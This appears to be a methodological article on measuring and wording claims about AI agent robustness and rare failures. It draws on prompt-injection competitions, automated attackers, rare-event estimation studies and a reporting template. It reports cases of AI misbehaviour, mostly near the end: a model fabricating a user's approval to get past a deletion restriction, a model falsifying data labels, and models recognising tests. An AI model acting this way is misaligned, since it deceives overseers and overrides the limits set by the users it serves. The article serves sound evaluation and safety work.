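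The success rate can rise sharply when an attacker gets more attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on this kind of task without safeguards. The attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and about a fifth of them withstood all 200 attempts. Breaking 11 of 14 scenarios would give a rate of 78.6%. If there were 14, the interval around that rate would run from about 49% to 95% even if the scenarios had been drawn at random.

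### Grading errors add up too

A best-of-k rate is only as good as the grader. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate for single attempts is

(share of real successes the grader catches) × α + (share of failed attacks it wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems that attackers each break half the time. The grader is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. In practice, two automated graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

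False alarms matter most for strong agents and large budgets. Suppose a grader has a 1% chance of marking each failed attack as a success, independently of the others. An agent that never fails then has a 39% chance of at least one recorded break in 50 attempts. If testers report a best-of-k rate, someone should check every break that counts towards it, which for the expense agent means looking in the ledger.

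### Two public competitions

Two competitions have produced far more attempts than any small test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The security company Gray Swan ran the second. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed it with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The competition's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

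The competition data can be read as either a search or a sample. As a search, they show that people could break every model, and in the first competition people did so for every kind of violation they were asked to produce. The second competition, read as a sample of attempts, shows large differences between models, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws both conclusions.

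But the 3% is an average over everyone who took part, including beginners and people trying out ideas. How often a working attack succeeds again is closer to what a robustness claim is about. Dziemian and colleagues later re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had broken a model broke it again. So although only one attempt in 200 got past Opus 4.5, someone who already has a working attack can expect it to succeed at least half the time in the scenario it was written for.

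The number of attempts made a similar difference in the first competition's results. Models violated their policies for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours after a single query, and the share approached 100% for most models after ten. Access also mattered, as attackers trying to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when they addressed the agent directly and 29.8% when they hid instructions in material it read.

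Opus 4.5's weakness was less uniform across scenarios. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. Its failures were probably concentrated in some scenarios, although uneven effort could also explain part of the gap.

The percentages also depend on the denominator and on what counts as success. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing by submissions instead of attempts raises the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it also left no trace in the agent's final message to the user. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half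 of these also met that condition. The 16% is probably more relevant to a company worried about the harmful action itself, such as a payment to the wrong account.

### Whether the data can rank the models

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so a model's attack success rate could partly reflect who attacked it. The organisers tried to prevent this by giving the models different false names for each participant and picking the default model at random. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and that rate.

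This helps less than it might seem, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Counting attackers doesn't show which models such a person concentrated on. Attempts by one person with one template are also clustered, so an interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

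The re-runs are a better basis for ranking because the models faced the same attacks, except that those that can't process images skipped the computer-use scenarios. Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51% and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 53%. The gap between the strongest model and the weak ones remains, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer last. Most of these attacks had first succeeded against the less robust models, which may make the models that resisted the original attackers look better.

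Attacks also transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Together with the competition rates, this is good evidence that Opus 4.5 was harder to break than the other models in these scenarios. The ranking of models with similar rates, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, is much less certain.

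Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn of conversation, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas real attackers would have to find this out. That access was generous, but an average over several hundred people of mixed skill isn't an upper bound on what the best of them can do, or on what a better attacker could do with the same access.

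### What a stronger attacker changes

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios it later uses for the test. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives results for two versions of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning on and without Anthropic's additional filters against prompt injection.

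| Agent | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Newer attacker, attempts | Newer attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 91% on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts, so the lower figure depended at least as much on the attacker as on the model. Comparisons between models also depend on the attacker. Opus 5 went from being more robust than Fable 5.1 to being less robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but a new attacker could change that order too.

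Anthropic regards the newer Shade as a stress test, not a simulation of real attackers, who usually can't practise on the system they want to attack and risk detection if they try 200 times. This is a fair reason not to expect a 91% success rate in use, but also a reason to state the attacker's access and number of attempts in any claim of robustness, because an insider at a company might be able to practise for weeks.

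It is also unclear what counts as the agent in the results for Fable 5.1. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened with about 64% of the requests in the test with the newer attacker. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

For a company that uses the product, the 57% is the relevant rate, because its users get both models. With the prompt injection filters on, the rate falls to 12.8%, though the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. The clean record on 2,826 requests is encouraging about Fable 5.1 on its own, but it covers only the requests that the hacking filter let through, and the ones it diverted may have contained the more dangerous attacks.

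Anthropic also reports results by number of attempts, using 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. The probability that an attacker broke Fable 5.1 was 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The best result for another developer's model was 9.2% within 15 attempts, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic leaves out models that took part in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

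These figures are much more useful than a single average, but they depend on more than the number of attempts. The Decoder earlier reported only 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began to include answers from fallback models. The attacks also come from a fixed collection, so the 15 attempts don't test against an attacker who studies 14 failures before making the last one.

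A zero success rate can depend on the attacks in the same way. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. The attackers had developed their attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the result measures how well those attacks transferred to Fable 5.1, not what the same people could do if they adapted to the new model and its safeguards. CAISI, which published advice on agent-hijacking tests a year before its report on the competition, argues that tests must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target and its defences.

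### What twelve runs can support

A small manual test can seriously weaken a claim that an agent is robust. If the expense agent pays the wrong person in 30% of re-runs with one forged receipt, an attacker who can submit that receipt five times has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5), provided the tries are independent. This is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access and number of tries can achieve, since a better forgery may succeed more often.

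Clean runs don't put an upper bound on how often attackers can succeed. If testers ran one forged receipt 25 times without the agent accepting it, the 95% upper bound on its success rate per try would be 11%. At that rate, a forger who sent it ten times would have a 70% chance of being paid. To bring the bound for ten tries below 5%, the testers would need 585 clean runs of that receipt. Even then, the bound would cover only forgers who keep sending the same receipt after it is rejected.

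When manual testers find no failures, their result can support only a claim about the attacks they tried. The claim should state the testers' access, skill, time and number of attempts. It carries more weight the more often the same testers break agents known to be weak.

In the clean version of the expense test, the testers ran each of the ten misleading attachments once. They can say that one try with each attachment did not get this version of the agent to pay the wrong person. They have no evidence about what would happen if a forger tried a second time.

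## Claims that failures are rare

A company that says its expense agent rarely pays the wrong person is making a claim about a rate. To support it, testers need an upper bound on the failure rate in a stated mix of scenarios. How low that bound must be depends on the volume of use. With 1,000 claims a month, a failure rate of 0.01% means one wrong payment about every ten months. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the same rate would mean 250,000 failures a day.

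The simplest way to bound the failure rate is to run the agent independently on scenarios drawn at random from real use. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to establish the same bound by more than half.

| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

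All the runs have to use the version of the agent that the company will deploy. The agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, the claim "below 0.1%" is correct, but the agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

Measuring a low failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about 10 million model calls to estimate a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

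### Limits that aviation engineers ran into

Engineers who certify aircraft software have faced this problem for decades. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

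*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

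Engineers can also extrapolate from how much a program improves as they fix its faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Progress slows because testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long period without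 failures to rule that out. The expense agent's testers would have the same problem if they changed its instructions after run 2,900.

Systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million, provided each test took a tenth of a second. An expense agent also receives relatively few inputs. If the company will accept one wrong payment in ten years, or one in 120,000 claims, the testers would need about 360,000 clean runs. At ten minutes per run, with 100 copies running at once, the test would take 25 days.

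Someone would also have to check 360,000 ledgers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. They thought more of the doubt therefore now concerns the test environment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. If the expense agent's grader misses half of all wrong payments, 2,995 runs without a recorded failure support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%. More runs don't correct this error, because the bound stays at twice what the testers think it is.

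The lowest failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and they also have to state their confidence in any rate they claim. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed lower limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though readers have often credited them with one.

### Testing risky scenarios more often

Plain sampling spends most of its runs on scenarios in which the agent almost never fails. Importance sampling tests failure-prone scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Before the test, the testers set q(x), the probability of drawing each scenario x, and they know its share of real use, p(x). Let y be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't. After N runs, the estimated failure rate is

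(1/N) Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

On average, this equals the real failure rate Σ p(x)f(x), as long as q(x) is above zero for every scenario that occurs in use and can fail. Reweighting the original 12 runs had no such guarantee, because nobody knew how likely a tester was to pick a particular receipt.

Suppose the testers now draw 200 claims at random from the company's past claims with misleading attachments and 200 from all its other claims. Each group makes up half of the test, so a run with a misleading attachment has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and an ordinary run has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The agent fails on 20 of the attachment claims and on none of the ordinary ones. The estimate is

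(20 × 0.04 + 0 × 1.96)/400 = 0.2%.

The standard error is about 0.04 percentage points, which suggests an interval from 0.12% to 0.28%. That interval is much too narrow because the calculation assumes that ordinary claims never fail. None of the 200 ordinary runs failed, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary claims is still 1.5%. A single failure among those runs would have raised the overall estimate from 0.2% to 0.69%. A team that reports the 0.2% estimate should also report the 1.5% upper bound.

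Agent A, from the earlier table, fails on 10% of misleading attachments and 0.1% of everything else. To estimate its failure rate most precisely, testers would use 84% of the runs on ordinary claims rather than half, because those claims are 98% of the mail. In the original hand-picked test, the share was 17%. Even with the best split, testers would need nearly half as many runs as with plain sampling for the same precision.

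The reduction in runs is large only when nearly all failures come from scenarios the testers can identify in advance. If agent A failed on one ordinary claim in a million, the best split would give 86% of the runs to misleading attachments and would need about a fortieth as many runs. But the testers would have to run a great many ordinary claims to learn that failures on them are so rare, unless they had some other reason to believe it.

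Failures are sometimes that concentrated. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions each of school maths problems by changing names and numbers. On a problem that asked how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern with the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing versions evenly, then draws the names and numbers that are common among the failures more often in the next round. After several rounds, they estimated the failure rate with the formula above. They also mixed in some draws from the original distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If a tenth of the draws come from that distribution, for example, no weight can exceed ten.

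For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this method needed 156 times fewer model calls than plain sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction was as low as 3.7-fold for another model and problem. The method also distinguished between two models that both answered over 99.9% of the versions of one problem correctly, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

These savings may not carry over to rarer failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of models and problems that produced too few failures to check the estimates. They also knew p(x) exactly because they wrote the list of versions themselves, and a company can't write such a list for next month's mail.

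### Making the agent itself fail more often

Importance sampling can also estimate how often the agent's own randomness makes it fail on a given receipt, when that chance is tiny. The testers build an altered model that fails more often, sample its outputs, and weight each output by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with five small chat models and 313 harmful requests. They first showed that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

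Angell and colleagues made refusals less likely by adding a vector to the models' internal activations, so they didn't have to sample 10,000 answers each time. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each of them. The estimated rate for the original is then 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.01%. In their tests, this matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, at rates of around 0.01%. But rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one request is a poor guide to the rate in use.

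The altered agent also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose that on a certain expense claim the original agent obeys a forged note in one run out of 100,000 and confuses two surnames in one out of 10,000. The altered agent obeys the note half the time but confuses surnames no more often than before. In 500 runs of the altered agent, the testers will see about 250 failures with the note and, 95% of the time, none with surnames. Their estimate will then be 0.001%, which is 11 times lower than the true rate of 0.011%. In most of the remaining cases, one surname failure turns up with a weight of about 1, and the estimate jumps to 0.2%, about 18 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate if the testers repeated the 500 runs many times.

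Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method uses gradient descent to change the model's weights so that the failure becomes more common, and limits how far the altered model moves from the original at each step. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, with more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. When estimating how often particular tokens (words or parts of words) appear, for probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Its estimates were still imprecise. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

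Yang and colleagues want to measure rare failures by agents, but long runs make the weights unstable. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the original and altered models differ by 1% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, so one such run can determine the whole estimate.

Engineers who test control systems in simulation have the same difficulty with long sequences. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) estimated failure rates over whole trajectories of four simulated systems, including a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. They changed only the disturbances, such as pushes on the pendulum, so everything else cancels in the weight. Likewise, if the expense agent's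 testers change only how often each kind of claim arrives, they don't need to know the model's probability for any token.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that developers had trained further to make a failure rarer. In one case, the model had to write code that compares secret tokens safely. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure before or after the extra training, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped. The researchers reversed the training's effect on the model's word choices and continued past the starting point until failures were common. They measured the failure rate there and extrapolated back. With up to about 1,000 graded outputs per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling, for failures as rare as about one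 in 100,000. The method needs the model's full word probabilities before and after the training.

### Restarting runs that get close to failure

Splitting methods leave the agent unchanged and spend more runs on trajectories that are approaching a failure. They rest on the rule that the probability of a sequence of stages is the product of the conditional probabilities:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(failure | stage 2).

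Suppose the expense agent finds two account numbers in one run out of ten. In a tenth of those runs, it decides that the employee has changed banks, and in a tenth of those, it pays without asking anyone. The failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. With plain sampling, the testers would need 1,000 runs on average to see one failure. With splitting, they start 100 runs, save the ten or so that reach the first stage, and start 100 new continuations from those. They repeat this at the second stage.

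If every run that reaches a stage has the same chance of reaching the next, 300 part-runs are as precise as about 3,400 complete runs. In practice, the chances differ, and ten continuations of the same transcript provide less information than ten of different ones. The testers also have to save and restore the mailbox and ledger along with the transcript, or the agent may continue in an environment where it has already paid.

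Testers also need a way to recognise that a run is getting closer to failure, which is often the hardest part. Liu and colleagues tested several signals for this with a method called weighted ensemble. They paused a model's partly written answers at intervals, sorted them into groups, and generated more continuations from the unusual groups. If they made four copies of an answer that stood for 1% of the probability, each copy stood for 0.25%. This keeps the estimate unbiased however they form the groups.

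The estimate is still unreliable when the groups are badly chosen. In one test, a small model wrote toxic endings to a children's story about once in 80,000 attempts. When Liu and colleagues formed the groups at random, the method estimated the rate as zero 91% of the time, even though it was unbiased. When they grouped answers first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score, the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than plain sampling, apparently because the early parts of a story don't yet show how it will end.

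Weighted ensemble has another advantage if testers later broaden what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate to 0.029%. Their best reused weighted ensemble samples gave almost exactly this rate. Two methods that sampled from altered distributions gave about 0.012%, because they concentrated on failures that met the original threshold.

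*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of very small models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched for suitable input text often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The earlier method could win when underestimates counted more, because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is probably the better error for someone claiming that an event is rare.

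In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of a jailbreak across a whole population of users, a stated share of whom are attackers. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, their estimates were on average within 2.6% of reference values, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Their method guarantees a limit on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, even if testers stop early. But a claim that failures are rare needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

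| Study | What the researchers tested | Probability of the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chat answers to harmful requests | About 0.01% | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers to maths problems | About 0.01% to 0.1% | Up to 156 times fewer model calls |
| Parulekar and Liu | One token from a very small model | One in 100,000 to one in a billion | Better than the best earlier method on two of three models |
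| Yang and colleagues | Text from two language models | Down to one in a billion | Over 800 times as efficient for the rarest events of one type |
| Liu and colleagues | Stories and chat answers | One in 80,000 to 4% | About twice as efficient on one story prompt |

All five studies measured single text outputs, as did Reichherzer and colleagues, and none tested an agent that uses tools. A researcher can generate and grade thousands of text outputs without having to reset a mailbox between runs. The reductions in the number of samples needed are good evidence that search can help with estimation when the probabilities are known, but they don't show that a test of the expense agent would need 156 times fewer runs.

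### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Testers can also try to predict rarer failures from the worst cases they have seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the riskiest queries log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line,

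log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The line predicts that one query in n will score above −(log n + b)/a, even when n is much larger than the number of queries tested.

Suppose the testers find that one claim in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a wrong payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. On the line through these two points, the negative log of the chance shrinks by a third each time claims become ten times rarer. If the line holds for rarer claims, one in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 has at least a 13% chance.

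Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, they could read the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model. Testers can't do that for a wrong payment that takes an agent 20 steps. To find out that one claim has a 0.1% chance of failure, they would have to run the agent on it thousands of times.

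*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecast tends to be too high. To draw the line, the tester has to assume how rare the highest score in the test is. The usual assumption makes that score look less rare than it typically is, so the line rises too quickly. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls overestimating "the safety-favorable direction".

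However, the forecast can be far too low if the test missed a rare kind of input that often fails. Suppose the expense agent always pays the wrong person when an employee has recently changed their name, which happens in one claim in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 claims has a 90% chance of including no such claim. In that case, the line would still predict a 4.6% chance of failure for the riskiest claim in 10,000, when the real chance is 100%. Drawing the line differently would not help, because the other claims contain no information about this kind.

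This problem has occurred in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of that chance was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

One proposal is to train models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. This training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a model has to keep a password secret, and 14-fold in a simple grid world with traps. Neither experiment involved an agent with tools like email or a browser.

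Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their method is unsuitable for hand-picked runs. If testers forged 12 receipts, a line through the ten highest scores would predict only what 100,000 more of the testers' forgeries might do.

### Failures that nobody can trigger

The methods described so far need at least some failures or near-failures, from either the original model or an altered one. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that for the most serious risks, testers may never find an input that causes a failure. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose a project that would cause large-scale harm. The assistant might propose such a project on so few inputs that no red team could find one. It might also recognise tests and behave well in them, making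 a mistake only very rarely.

They suggest treating the red team as a process that produces inputs, and asking how likely that process is to produce a harmful one. This probability can be above zero even if the team never succeeds. They want to estimate it from the model's internal workings. Suppose a harmful action requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which can be calculated without finding an input that activates them all.

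The argument is weakest where it assumes that the 20 features are independent. If a single unusual kind of request activates all of them together, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The earlier method that tended to overestimate in Parulekar and Liu's tests also treats parts of the activations as independent, and they blame this assumption for its errors. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. The center's argument is a good reason to develop such methods, but a company can't yet use them to support a claim that its agent rarely fails.

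### What a team with a dozen runs can use

Twelve manual runs can't support a claim of rarity by any of these methods. They can help to plan a test that might, because they suggest which kinds of scenario the agent finds difficult. Importance sampling over kinds of scenario is the most practical choice, since it works without access to the model's internals. The hand-picked runs stay out of the estimate, and the team draws new ones. To calculate the estimate and let others check it, the team has to record:

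- the kinds of scenario, the rule for sorting cases into them, and a kind called "anything else", so that every case has a place;
- how common each kind is in real use, and the data behind that figure;
- the probability of drawing each scenario, which the team sets before the test;
- the result of every run, including crashes and repeats;
- the version of the agent and the failure criterion.

The second item is also uncertain. If the company found misleading attachments in 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled claims, the true share of claims with such attachments could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the agent failed on 10% of those claims, they would add between 0.12 and 0.31 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

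The team could also use a simple form of splitting if it can save and restore the whole environment. It should fix the stages in advance and record how many runs start from each stage and how many reach the next. It must restart from a random selection of the runs that reached a stage. Continuations of a transcript that went wrong, like those from step nine in the earlier example, give a rate for that transcript only.

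The methods that alter the model are practical for its developer, or for a team using a model with downloadable weights. A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't change the model's activations or see all its token probabilities.

Unless the team has other evidence that ordinary claims are safe, it still needs as many clean runs on them as plain sampling would require for the same bound on the failure rate.

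## Wording a claim and checking someone else's

A team with only a dozen hand-picked runs can still make true, useful claims about them. The table lists seven common claims and the minimum evidence each needs. Someone checking another team's report can find its claim in the table and look for that evidence in the report.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One run that meets the failure criterion in a valid scenario, with a checked outcome |
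| It recurs in this scenario | At least one more failure in fresh runs of the scenario from the start, and the number of those runs |
| It happens at this rate in use | Runs on scenarios drawn from real use with known probabilities, and an interval around the rate |
| It is rarer than a stated rate | An upper bound below that rate from such runs, for example 299 independent random runs without a failure for 1% |
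| The agent withstood this attacker | The attacker's access, skill and attempt budget, and the result of every attempt |
| We found no failure of this kind | A description of what the testers searched and how; to suggest that there is none, also how often the same search finds a known failure |
| The new version is safer | Results for both versions on the same randomly drawn scenarios, or from fresh searches of equal effort |

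### The expense test in words

For the version with one failure, a sound sentence would be: "On one of 12 claims, ten of which we chose for their misleading attachments, the agent paid the wrong person; we ran each claim once and don't know how often this would happen in use." A poor sentence would be "The agent pays the wrong person in 8% of cases", because 12 hand-picked runs can't show how often the agent would fail in use. A developer might prefer "In rare cases, the agent may pay the wrong person", but the runs can't show that failures are rare either.

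For the version without a failure, "We found no evidence that the agent pays the wrong person" would be a poor sentence, because it would be just as true if the testers had run nothing. A sound sentence would be: "The agent paid the right person on all 12 claims we chose, 10 of which had misleading attachments, but we tried each claim only once and haven't measured how often our tests catch an agent with this weakness."

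The sound sentences are longer because they describe the test. If a summary has no room for that, "The agent passed 12 tests that we picked by hand" is short and accurate.

### What a report has to record

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for reporting a test that found nothing. Developers would complete it for each model and each kind of harm. Many of the entries are calculated from a few basic facts. Kaur asks for the type of procedure, such as a fixed list of prompts or an adaptive campaign. Hand-picked agent runs also need separate entries for the selection rule and the attempt budget. The expense agent's testers might fill in the essentials like this.

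| Item | Entry for the clean expense test |
|---|---|
| Agent | Version of the model, its instructions, software and permissions |
| Failure criterion | Any payment to someone other than the employee who is owed it, checked in the ledger |
| Selection rule | Ten claims picked because the testers suspected a weakness, two ordinary claims, none drawn at random |
| Counting unit | One run on one claim |
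| Exact counts | 0 failures in 12 runs, with no run dropped or repeated |
| Dependence | Ten attachments made from four templates |
| Control results | None; nobody has tried these claims on an agent with a known weakness |
| Attempt budget | One try per claim, two testers, three days, no changes in response to results |

Kaur argues that developers already have the necessary data when they run a test. They do have the counts, but getting control results can take many extra campaigns. A team without control results can still write "none", as in the table, so the reader knows that the clean result is hard to weigh. For harms that may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur recommends stating that clean results can't settle the matter and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

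Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one measured result in them came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents gave the information about dependence that a reader would need to interpret such a rate.

Some documents from 2026 are better. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. From this, a reader can calculate an interval of 0.10% to 0.27% for the rate on that task, if the runs were independent. Apollo added that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had little time for testing and the model often mentioned in its reasoning that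 it was being tested.

### "Rare" and "did not observe" in 2026

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Anthropic's internal monitoring found "rare instances (less than 0.01% of monitored completions)" of the model getting around restrictions to finish a user's task. In one instance, the model needed the user's approval to delete something, so it quoted an approval the user had never written.

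A completion is one response from the model, and an agent run usually contains many. If runs averaged 200 completions and none contained more than one bad one, one bad completion in 10,000 would mean one bad run in 50. Few companies would call wrong payments rare at that rate. Anthropic had given the same upper limit, fewer than 0.01% of completions, for Claude Opus 5, so readers can't use these figures to tell which model produces bad completions less often.

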